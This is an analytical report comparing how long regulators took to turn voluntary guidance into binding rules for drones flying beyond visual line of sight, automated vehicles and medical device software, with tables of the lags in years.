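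The proposal would end BVLOS waivers under Part 107, according to the drone news site DroneXL. Pilot Institute, a training company, objected that this would ground operators who have flown manually for years and cannot afford highly automated systems.

### Who gives way?

The most disputed part of the proposal is which aircraft must yield. Small drones under Part 107 must always give way. The 2022 committee recommended giving drones priority over any crewed aircraft not broadcasting its position (Aviation Today, 2022), and the FAA included a version of this in the proposal.

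The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) describes a proposal to give drones "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft", with four exceptions. A drone would yield to aircraft that broadcast their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, and to aircraft taking off or landing. It would also yield to any manned aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, a pilot without a transmitter would have to keep clear of the drone.

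A drone can easily receive another aircraft's position broadcast, but it needs radar, cameras or microphones to detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast. The FAA would require drones to detect these aircraft only around the busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Some drone manufacturers thought even this was unrealistic and wanted more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters.

Pilots' groups replied that many older aircraft cannot reasonably carry the equipment and that newcomers to the airspace should be responsible for avoiding collisions. Small drones are also hard to spot from a cockpit, and pilots cannot yield to something they cannot see. The 2024 Act also directed the FAA to consider aircraft with limited manoeuvrability or technology, including hot-air balloons.

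The FAA considered requiring transmitters on every crewed aircraft below 500 feet but left the requirement out because of the cost. Some commenters still preferred it, and the FAA noted great interest in cheap portable devices as an alternative to ADS-B Out.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the proposal's use of population density. Density is a good measure of how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to the risk of meeting another aircraft, since low-flying aircraft can be common over sparsely populated areas. CSIS would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position wherever encounters are likely, and would encourage transmitters as a second layer of protection. This seems the better design, though it depends on detection equipment that many commenters regard as expensive and unproven.

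More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments touched on right of way. The FAA refused to extend the original comment period, which closed on 6 October 2025, but on 28 January 2026 it reopened comments on right of way for two weeks. It asked whether suitable portable devices existed and whether RTCA DO-282C, an existing industry standard for them, could be used.

DroneXL blames the dispute for the missed February deadline, and the dates support this, since the FAA was still collecting comments when the deadline passed. But the agency sent its final text to the White House five months after the comment window closed. The much longer delay came earlier, between the committee's report and the proposal, and it is unclear how much of that time was spent on right of way. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the submission did not make the final text public,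 so outsiders could not tell how the FAA had settled the question.

### Europe's route through SORA

The EU allowed flights beyond the pilot's sight years earlier, under a general regulation that provided for individual approval. It relied on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities that has no power to make law. JARUS published the first edition in June 2017 and the second in January 2019.

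The method scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to other aircraft, then combines the two. For example, under the second edition, a drone three metres across flying beyond the pilot's sight over thinly populated land has a ground risk of 4 if the operator has an adequate emergency plan. The method does not cover ground risks above 7. If the drone flies low over the countryside, away from airports, its air risk is in the second lowest of four classes. Together these give an assurance level of III out of VI. The level determines how strictly the operator must show that it meets 24 safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and loss of the control link.

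The European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2019/947 on 24 May 2019. It divides flights into an open category for low-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation, a specific category for medium-risk flights, and a certified category for the most dangerous ones. An operator in the specific category normally needs authorisation from its national authority, based on a risk assessment. The Regulation lists what the assessment must contain but does not mention SORA.

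In October 2019 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published SORA as an accepted means of compliance. The rules were due to apply from 1 July 2020, but the Commission postponed them to 31 December because of the pandemic. Without that postponement the lag would have been 3.0 years.

Comparing the EU's 3.5 years with Part 108's 9.4 or more would exaggerate the difference. Most European operators who use SORA still apply for permission, as American waiver holders do, but they follow a common method set in advance. The FAA has tried to write a rule that makes most such applications unnecessary, which is harder. If the United States had treated the waiver clause in Part 107 as its general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, the US count would have ended in 2016, before ASTM's standard existed.

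### The international annexes

International law on pilotless flight is older than any of these codes. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special authorisation. ICAO sets the detailed rules in annexes to the treaty.

ICAO formed a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007 and published its first guidance, Circular 328, in 2011. The first binding provisions, in an amendment to Annex 2 on the rules of the air, applied from 15 November 2012. They required drones crossing borders to have airworthiness certificates, certified operators and licensed pilots. But ICAO had not yet written the standards for those certificates and licences, so the amendment mainly settled who had to give permission.

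The first duty took 1.4 years, but the detailed standards that make it workable took about 15.4 years. ICAO replaced the study group with a permanent panel in 2014 and published a detailed manual in 2015. Standards for remote pilots' licences applied from 3 November 2022. ICAO set 26 November 2026 as the date for most of the remaining standards, including those for the airworthiness of remotely piloted aircraft, their radio control links, and the duties of companies that fly them internationally.

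Writing technical standards for aircraft that rarely crossed borders took most of the time. The adoption procedure does not explain the difference, because it is much like tacit acceptance under SOLAS. ICAO's Council can adopt an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the annex takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove.

The standards are also less binding than a SOLAS amendment, because a state that cannot or will not follow one may notify ICAO of the difference and keep its own rule. The annexes cover international flights, so a drone that stays in one country falls mainly under national law. The June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to look for ways to keep American drones outside the international requirements even when they fly to US-owned facilities on the high seas, such as offshore platforms.

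## How long have automated driving rules taken?

Binding rules on automated driving came between 3.4 and 13 years after the first voluntary text, depending on the country and on how much of the driving the machine does. The United States still has no general federal rule, more than ten years after its first guidance. Governments could start with advice because companies could often test self-driving cars under existing traffic laws, which were written for human drivers, by putting a test driver behind the wheel. Companies that wanted to fly drones for work had to wait for the law to change.

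### Levels, codes and self-assessments

Most later rules take some of their terms from J3016, a technical standard that SAE International, an engineers' association, published on 16 January 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the car does no sustained driving. At Level 1 it either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set limits, and the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can stop safely without a person taking over, but it works only in certain places or conditions. Level 5 would work wherever a human can drive. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system, or ADS.

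J3016 contains no safety requirements, tests or pass marks, so a company can follow it fully and still build a dangerous car.

The British Department for Transport published a code of practice for testing automated vehicles on 19 July 2015. Under the code, a trained driver or remote operator should be ready to take control at any moment, the vehicle should carry a data recorder, and the company should insure the trial. The code had no legal force of its own, but the Department warned that ignoring it could count against a company in court.

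The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its first full guidance on 20 September 2016. The agency asked companies for a letter on each new system covering 15 subjects, from crash data to cybersecurity. On 12 September 2017, under a new president, it replaced the letter with a "voluntary safety self-assessment" on 12 subjects that companies could choose whether to publish. NHTSA did not approve these documents, and companies did not have to wait for a reply before putting cars on the road. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, published a self-assessment a month later. These documents give more information about how a company works on safety than about how safe its cars are.

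Each lag in the table runs from the government's first voluntary text, or from J3016 if it had none. Counting every lag from J3016 would add 1.5 years to the British lag and 2.7 years to the American lag for a general safety rule. NHTSA also issued a policy statement in May 2013, but its recommendations were for state governments deciding whether to allow tests.

| Matter | First voluntary text | Binding rule passed | First application | Lag in years |
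|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: automated driving with a driver on standby | 16 January 2014 | 16 June 2017 | 21 June 2017 | 3.4 |
| US: crash reporting for automated vehicles | 20 September 2016 | 29 June 2021 | July 2021 | 4.8 |
| UN: automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) | 16 January 2014 | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 | 7.0 |
| Germany: driverless vehicles in approved areas | 16 January 2014 | 12 July 2021 | 28 July 2021 | 7.5 |
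| EU: approval of fully automated vehicles | 16 January 2014 | 5 August 2022 | 15 September 2022 | 8.7 |
| UK: authorisation of self-driving vehicles | 19 July 2015 | 20 May 2024 | Planned for second half of 2027 | More than 11.3; 12 to 12.5 if on time |
| UN: automated driving in general (Regulation 185) | 16 January 2014 | 24 June 2026 | Due about 30 January 2027 | More than 12.8; 13.0 if on time |
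| US: automatic emergency braking | 17 March 2016 | 9 May 2024 | Set for 1 September 2029 | More than 10.7; 13.5 if on time |
| US: general safety rule for automated driving | 20 September 2016 | None | None | More than 10.2 |

Nevada passed a law on autonomous cars in 2011 and California in 2012, both before the voluntary standard J3016 existed, so the lag in those states would be negative.

### A treaty rule for one feature

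The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets international vehicle rules. In June 2020 it adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for a Level 3 system. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car holds its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The original version allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier against oncoming traffic, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. When the system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond within about ten seconds, the car must bring itself to a stop. The system must also check that the driver is still available and record when it was on. An amendment two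 years later raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

Seven years is quick for a treaty rule on a new technology. The narrow scope helped, because the drafters could write specific tests for one feature on one kind of road. Nobody can write a similar set of tests for a robotaxi, which has to deal with whatever it encounters in a city.

### What the 2026 UN rules demand

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum voted for rules that cover automated driving in general rather than one feature or road type. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Canadian delegate traced the work back a decade. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the intensive drafting took two years and followed earlier groundwork. The lag would be 7.6 years if counted from the World Forum's non-binding framework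 document of June 2019, but that document instructed the Forum's own working groups, not manufacturers.

The drafters kept to their timetable. In June 2024 Richard Damm, chair of the working party on automated vehicles, said the group planned to have the regulation ready for mid-2026, as The Star's *UN* (2024) reported. By contrast, the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships slipped by a year and a half over a similar period.

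The rules replace most pass-or-fail tests with duties on the manufacturer. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, a manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers a vehicle from design to the end of its life on the road, and must let internal and external auditors inspect the system. Shipping companies have had a similar duty under the ISM Code since 1998.

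The manufacturer must also define the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is built for (areas, road types, speeds, weather, light and other traffic). It then writes a safety case for that domain, consisting of claims, arguments for them, and evidence. For example, it might claim that the car will avoid a pedestrian who steps out at dusk, argue this from the range of the sensors and how quickly the car brakes, and give test results as evidence. The whole case must show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable".

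The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Because a company can run millions of simulated miles cheaply, it must show that its simulator is credible and state the simulator's limits, and the authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests. Once the cars are in use, the company must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, and revise its list of hazards. Each car carries a tamper-protected recorder.

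The rules also contain general statements about driving, such as that an ADS "shall not cause a collision". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But Sidley points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. For example, it sets no maximum crash rate per million kilometres.

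University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes the engineer Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the rules, calling this "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations". The approach suits a technology whose failures engineers cannot list in advance, but it demands a lot of whoever reads the safety case. The manufacturer knows the system far better than the official does, and two authorities could read the same argument and disagree about what is reasonable. The drafters are writing separate guidance on interpretation, which should reduce such disagreements.

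### Two treaties, two meanings of "adopted"

Two committees voted on near-identical texts on the same day, under two treaties with different legal effects, though press reports said that the World Forum had "adopted" global rules.

The 1958 Agreement has 62 parties, among them Japan, Britain and the EU countries. The text under this agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. A lenient authority's approval would therefore count abroad too. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to this agreement. They voted, with ten others, under the 1998 Agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to CTV News. The text under the 1998 Agreement is a global technical regulation, a model that each country must write into its own law before any company has to obey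 it. Votes require a qualified majority under the 1958 Agreement and consensus under the 1998 one, according to the European Commission (2025).

Under the 1998 treaty, the global technical regulation became "established" on the day of the vote, but that imposed no duty on manufacturers. Article 7.1 of the United Nations' *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) obliges a government that voted yes to put the text through its own rule-making and seek a decision "expeditiously". The government may still decide against adopting it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the government would then notify the Forum in writing and give the reason.

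Regulation 185 had not formally become law on the day of the vote either, because the 1958 Agreement gives its parties time to object, much like tacit acceptance under SOLAS. United Nations (2026), the UN's notice to governments dated 30 July 2026, states that the Regulation "will be considered as adopted" unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, and that it will enter into force on the day it is adopted. In treaty terms, the Regulation has therefore not yet been adopted. The table uses the date of the vote because the Regulation can pass without any further action by governments.

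The notice also settles a disagreement in press reports about when the rules start. Six months from 30 July 2026 is 30 January 2027, which matches what an official of the working party told the news agency AFP, in the CTV News report, that he expected. UN News gave "roughly one month" from the vote, or about the end of July 2026. That date probably came from confusing entry into force with the notice, which went out about a month after the vote. The delay is normal. GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026) lists an amendment on another subject that the Forum approved in June 2025 and that took effect on 11 January 2026.

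The global technical regulation will not become binding everywhere on a single date. China is the closest to binding national rules of the three large countries outside the 1958 Agreement. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that China's industry ministry had finished drafting a compulsory national standard, which was awaiting approval. The standard covers the core of the UN text and adds more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and uniform test scenarios, evidently so that inspectors can check compliance. In the United States, Sidley's lawyers expect that the government "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its regulations, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither.

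Without waiting for Geneva, the EU adopted its own regulation in August 2022, which allowed manufacturers to seek approval for fully automated vehicles, at first in small series. It also relies on a safety management system and evidence from several kinds of test. In 2026 the EU amended the regulation to add specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

### Germany and Britain

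Germany was the first large European country to legislate for automated driving. An act of June 2017 allowed drivers to hand over to an automated system and turn away from the road, as long as they could take over again when the system prompted them. The act also required a data recorder. It set the traffic-law conditions for Level 3 before any car on sale offered it, and more than three years before manufacturers could get a Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157.

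In the same month, a government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. One was that, in an unavoidable accident, software must not choose between people based on age, sex or other personal features. An act that took effect on 28 July 2021, 4.1 years later, made this rule binding. The act also requires accident-avoidance software to put human life above property. This is a rare case of a purely ethical recommendation becoming vehicle law almost unchanged.

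The 2021 act also allowed driverless vehicles in regular service. The company needs an operating permit from the federal motor authority and a state authority's approval of the area where the vehicle will run. A human "technical supervisor" monitors the vehicle remotely and can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not steer. The government issued the detailed procedures only in the summer of 2022, so a company could hardly have applied before then. Counting to 1 July 2022 lengthens the lag from 7.5 to 8.5 years.

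Britain started with a testing code and took longer. A 2018 act required insurers to compensate victims of automated car crashes first and recover the money afterwards. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland then spent more than three years reviewing the remaining legal questions, and reported in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024, 8.8 years after the testing code.

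The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the seat will be immune from prosecution for the car's driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car misleadingly as self-driving.

Most of the British Act needs further regulations before it can operate, and the government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers said they would bring forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026. In a University of Warwick comment in late June 2026, Khastgir still described the first passenger trials as coming later that year. The three years from the Act to its planned full application make up about a quarter of the time between Britain's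 voluntary code and its binding rules.

### The United States

Congress came close to passing a general statute in 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September. The bill would have made the voluntary safety assessments compulsory and given NHTSA two years to write the rule. It would also have let each manufacturer exempt as many as 100,000 vehicles a year from existing standards, up from 2,500, and barred states from setting their own design rules. If it had become law, the United States might have moved from voluntary to binding rules in little more than three years.

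A companion bill left its Senate committee that October but never got a floor vote. Several senators objected that it would override state rules before any federal standard existed to replace them, and that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Both bills died when that Congress ended, and later versions also failed.

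Representative Bob Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, in February 2026. According to Covington (2026), it would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and let developers remove steering wheels and pedals. By June, the committee considering it had not reached a bipartisan agreement.

Legislation on autonomous trucks has advanced further because a different House committee handles it. On 22 May 2026 the transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with a section on autonomous trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) refers to this committee vote, not a vote of the full House. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a documented safety case,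 that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. A person would have to ride in school buses and in trucks carrying hazardous goods.

The bill would also give legal force to several definitions from J3016, a vocabulary engineers first published in 2014, by incorporating them by reference. This would include definitions from later editions that the Secretary of Transportation adopts.

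The truck section will probably not become law this year. Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time* reported that the Senate had not produced its own highway bill. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, reported that Congress then extended the existing law to 11 December 2026. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expected Congress to write the long-term bill in 2027, after the November elections, with many new members on the House committee. The committee's likely Democratic leader wants to start from the 2026 text, while Davis, who works for an advocacy group, wants to discard it. Either way, a bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again. If the truck section became law during 2027, its two-year deadline would fall in 2029.

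In January 2025, days before a change of president, NHTSA proposed another voluntary scheme, AV STEP, under which companies could have submitted to closer federal review. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Covington reports that industry comments suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. NHTSA has also announced new guidance to update its 2017 text.

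Much of NHTSA's rule-making in 2026 removes obstacles to automated vehicles. Existing standards are written for a driver who needs to see the gear position, look through a clear windscreen and press a brake pedal. The agency has proposed dropping such requirements for vehicles with no manual controls. Shipowners and drone operators needed similar relief, though an American company can avoid the problem by fitting its system to an ordinary car. The administration is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These would be the first federal standards for the driving itself.

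States fill part of the gap. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026), published in June, reports on a new Texas safety law. It also mentions two Waymo incidents in the state that year. One car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March, and another drove into flood water in April.

Crash reporting is the only federal duty written specifically for automated driving. NHTSA's 2016 guidance asked companies to record and share crash data. On 29 June 2021 the agency ordered more than a hundred named companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system, or face fines. It needed no new statute or public rule-making because it used its existing power to demand information from manufacturers. This largely explains why the 4.8-year lag between the guidance and the order is the shortest of the American ones.

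An order made this way is also easy to change. NHTSA lightened the reporting requirements in 2025. A US agency needs White House approval to collect information from the public, and each approval lasts at most three years. In 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate its approval for another three years with the lighter requirements. The reports still lead to investigations. In May 2026 the agency opened one into the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. For trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act would turn the order into a permanent regulation.

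### The emergency braking pledge

On 17 March 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, announced that 20 carmakers had promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. This system applies the brakes if the driver does not react to an obstacle. The carmakers, which together sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, would fit it to nearly all cars and light trucks by 1 September 2022, and to heavier pickups three years later.

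An ISO standard for such systems dates from 2013, but it described how they should perform without suggesting that every car should have one, so the period measured here starts with the pledge. Ten of the carmakers had agreed to the idea in principle in September 2015, and counting from then would add half a year.

NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the equipment standard three years sooner than a regulation could. Safety advocates had asked the agency for a binding rule in January 2016, and it refused a year later, partly because of the pledge. Companies often make such pledges to forestall a law.

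All 20 carmakers kept their promise, and by the model year after the 2022 deadline they were fitting automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of their light vehicles. But the performance standard they had agreed to was low. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both tests, and it did not have to detect pedestrians.

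Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic emergency braking in the infrastructure act of November 2021. NHTSA proposed one in June 2023 and published the final rule on 9 May 2024. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, and to brake for pedestrians by day and by night. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year, at a cost of about $23 a car. Nearly every new car already had some form of automatic braking by then, so the rule's effect would come from improving those systems.

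The carmakers had not promised to meet the 62-mile-per-hour test. Their trade association argued that it was not practicable with available technology, asked NHTSA to reconsider, and sued in January 2025. In the agency's own tests, one model, a Toyota Corolla, had met nearly all the requirements.

The final rule gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, 13.5 years after the pledge. The proposal had allowed about three years for most requirements, and the final rule allows five. The date could move again. Covington's 2026 review shows that NHTSA, at the industry's request, postponed the deadline for new seat belt warnings to September 2028 and proposed a three-year delay for seat belt anchorage tests on heavy vehicles.

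European carmakers faced a binding duty much sooner than American ones. The EU required automatic emergency braking on new car models from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024. American carmakers had it on most new cars at about the same time, under a voluntary commitment. The gap is wider for braking that detects pedestrians, which the EU required on all new cars from July 2026, three years before the American date.

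## How long have medical device software rules taken?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal power over medical devices before most of them contained software. Congress gave it that power in 1976, and binding rules on how manufacturers made devices took effect in December 1978. The FDA could therefore already keep a scanner off the market when a company added software to it, whereas shipowners and drone operators were waiting for rules that would let them operate at all. Most voluntary texts on medical software explain how to meet general duties that are already law, and only some have become binding themselves.

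| Matter | First voluntary text | Binding rule adopted | First application | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: validating software as part of design | April 1991 | 7 October 1996 | 1 June 1997 | 6.1 |
| EU: life-cycle principles for software | 9 May 2006 | 5 September 2007 | 21 March 2010 | 3.9 |
| US and EU: the standard IEC 62304 itself | 9 May 2006 | None | None | More than 20.6 |
| US: ISO 13485 on quality management | 1996 | 2 February 2024 | 2 February 2026 | 29.6 |
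| EU: risk classes for stand-alone software | 9 December 2013 | 5 April 2017 | 26 May 2021 | 7.5 |
| US: cybersecurity | 2 October 2014 | 29 December 2022 | 29 March 2023 | 8.5 |
| US: pre-approved change plans (optional) | 2 April 2019 | 29 December 2022 | 29 December 2022 | 3.7 |
| Several countries: machine-learning principles | 27 October 2021 | None | None | More than 5.1 |

We count the lag for ISO 13485 from 1 July 1996 because we use 1 July for any text dated only by year. We include change plans only for comparison, because companies don't have to use them.

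### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had relied on software for safety functions that hardware performed on earlier machines. The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error that led to the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

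The FDA had no specific rules on software, but on 10 February 1987 it declared the Therac-25 defective under US law and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. AECL had offered mainly to correct the software. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock, because its officials did not believe they could find every fault in the program. AECL revised its plan until the FDA accepted it that summer.

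After the accidents, the FDA extended its procedures and guidelines to software, according to Leveson and Turner. In September 1987 it drafted a policy on which computer products it would regulate. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA issues software guidance* (1991) reported the first draft of a guideline on good manufacturing practice for computerised devices, and the table counts from that draft. The agency never finished a general software policy. Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), a law firm's history of the subject, says the FDA gave up because the products multiplied and diversified too quickly.

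The FDA regulated device software through its general quality rule. In 1990, Congress let the agency regulate device design after finding that faulty design caused a large share of recalls. The FDA then studied recalls from 1983 to 1991 and traced more than 90% of software-related failures to design errors, usually a failure to validate the software before routine production. Validation means checking that the finished program does what its users need. The quality rule, issued in October 1996, made validation compulsory for device software from 1 June 1997, though the FDA held off enforcing the design requirements for another year.

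FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, a non-binding document from 2002, explains how the quality rule applies to software. This detailed advice came after the binding duty, the reverse of the usual order.

### IEC 62304, a voluntary standard that is hard to avoid

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, published IEC 62304 in May 2006. It covers the software life cycle, from planning a program to maintaining it after release. The developer writes down requirements, designs the program, tests its parts and then the whole, controls each version and investigates reported problems. How much of this the developer must do depends on the software's safety class: A if a failure cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The standard does not prescribe a programming method or set a maximum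 error rate.

In the EU, the law sets general requirements for devices, and the Commission lists "harmonised" standards that give the details. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities assume that its device meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). The EU gave the European edition, EN 62304, this status in November 2008. From 21 March 2010, an amending directive required manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art, taking account of life-cycle principles. Taking account of these principles thus became a legal duty within 3.9 years, while following the standard remained one way of meeting that duty.

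The count could also start earlier, with a 1996 standard on programmable medical equipment that already dealt with software. The Official Journal of the European Union (2016) shows that the EU had listed that standard since November 1997. Counting from mid-1996 would lengthen the European lag to about 13.7 years.

The FDA uses a similar mechanism, the recognised standard. A 1997 statute allowed it to recognise standards that companies could use to satisfy parts of a submission, and FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number* (2008) describes the procedure. A company declares that it conforms to the standard instead of sending some of the evidence it would otherwise send.

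By 2015 regulators in most large markets accepted IEC 62304, but none required it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group in which national regulators try to align their rules, set out the position in eight jurisdictions in its *Statement regarding Use of IEC 62304:2006* (2015). China had translated the standard and recommended it from June 2009. Brazil let companies cite it in their technical files. Australia and Canada accepted other methods if they were "equivalent or better".

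That last condition explains much of the pressure to conform. A company with its own development method has to show that the method is at least as good as IEC 62304, which in practice means comparing the two clause by clause. Once it has filled the gaps, it has done most of what the standard requires and has also written a justification that companies following the standard do not need. If it sells in several countries, it may have to defend the method to each regulator.

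Reviewers add to the pressure to follow the standard. In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies must approve most devices above the lowest risk class. Their association, Team-NB, hosts *EN 62304:2006* (2015), an FAQ guide that takes its definitions from the standard. In the United States, FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages developers to consider the standard. For lower-risk software, a company can submit a declaration of conformity to the standard instead of a written summary of how it maintains the software and controls versions.

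The standard has since lost its formal status for new devices in the EU. Its old listing applied under directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced on 26 May 2021. European Commission (2026), dated 17 June, does not include EN 62304 in its list of harmonised standards under that regulation, although the main standard on electrical safety was added that day. Many other standards are also missing, and European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024) counted only 26 harmonised standards out of 277 requested. The European standards body CENELEC also abandoned a draft revision of EN 62304 in March 2026, according to its *Health software* (2021).

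Manufacturers still have to show that they develop software according to the state of the art, and IEC 62304 remains the obvious benchmark. Its influence now probably comes more from certifiers' expectations than from its place on an official list. On the common clock it is an unfinished case of more than 20.6 years, but for most of that time companies selling software in several large markets have had little practical freedom to ignore it.

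### ISO 13485 and the US quality rule

ISO 13485 describes a quality management system for medical devices that covers how a company controls its design work, suppliers, production, complaints and corrections. IEC 62304 depends on such a system because good development practice does little if nobody tracks faults after release.

ISO first issued ISO 13485 in 1996, the same year the FDA issued its own quality rule. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that the agency worked with the ISO committee in the 1990s to keep its rule consistent with the committee's drafts. Later editions of the standard moved even closer to the American rule. For more than two decades, companies that sold both in the United States and abroad ran two similar sets of audits and paperwork.

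In 2012, before it changed the law, the FDA began a pilot in which it accepted companies' ISO 13485 audit reports. It then joined a programme with four other countries under which one audit can serve several regulators. It proposed to adopt the standard on 23 February 2022 and published the final rule on 2 February 2024, giving companies two years to prepare. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and that the agency changed its inspections the same day.

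The FDA's rule incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, which makes that edition the legal text. The FDA also added some definitions and record-keeping duties, and the US statute prevails where it conflicts with the standard.

The FDA regulated quality management throughout the 29.6-year lag, so the lag is a poor measure of how long American companies could neglect it. The agency describes the new requirements as substantially similar to the old ones and expects the change to save a net $532 million a year, almost all of it for industry. It received fewer than 100 comments, nearly all supporting the aim. The 3.9 years from proposal to application show how long an uncontroversial conversion takes once a regulator decides on it.

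Canada moved earlier, requiring ISO 13485 certification to sell higher-risk devices from 1 January 2003, about 6.5 years after the standard first appeared. The FDA had its own working rule, so it had less reason to adopt an outside one.

### Cybersecurity

Many medical devices connect to hospital networks or the internet, where an attacker could disable them or alter a treatment. According to SWQual, a software quality consultancy, the FDA issued guidance on designing secure devices in October 2014 and on securing devices already in use in December 2016. In the 2014 guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers to identify threats during design and to describe their protections when they applied to sell a device. In the 2016 guidance, it asked them to watch for new weaknesses and fix the dangerous ones promptly.

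The FDA could already refuse devices it considered unsafe, but it wanted explicit authority over security. In mid-2022, a bill renewing the fees that companies pay for FDA reviews included a section granting this authority, but Congress dropped it from the final version. Congress restored the section in the government spending act that President Biden signed on 29 December 2022.

Since 29 March 2023, an application for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must include three things:

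- a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with updates and patches
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other components in the program

The last item lets a hospital check whether a newly discovered flaw in a common component affects its equipment. Failing to meet these duties violates federal law. The FDA gave companies some leeway until 1 October 2023, after which it could refuse an incomplete application without reviewing it.

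The move from voluntary guidance to binding rules took 8.5 years, counting from the FDA's 2014 guidance, or 9.0 years if the leeway period is included. Counting from January 2005, when the FDA published a short document about patching commercial software in networked devices, would give 18.2 years. The 2014 guidance is the better starting point because it covered security in the design of any device and listed what companies should submit.

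The statute does not apply to equipment that hospitals bought before it took effect, unless the manufacturer later seeks approval for a changed version. Hospitals keep some devices for ten years or more, so older devices will remain in use long after the rules formally became binding.

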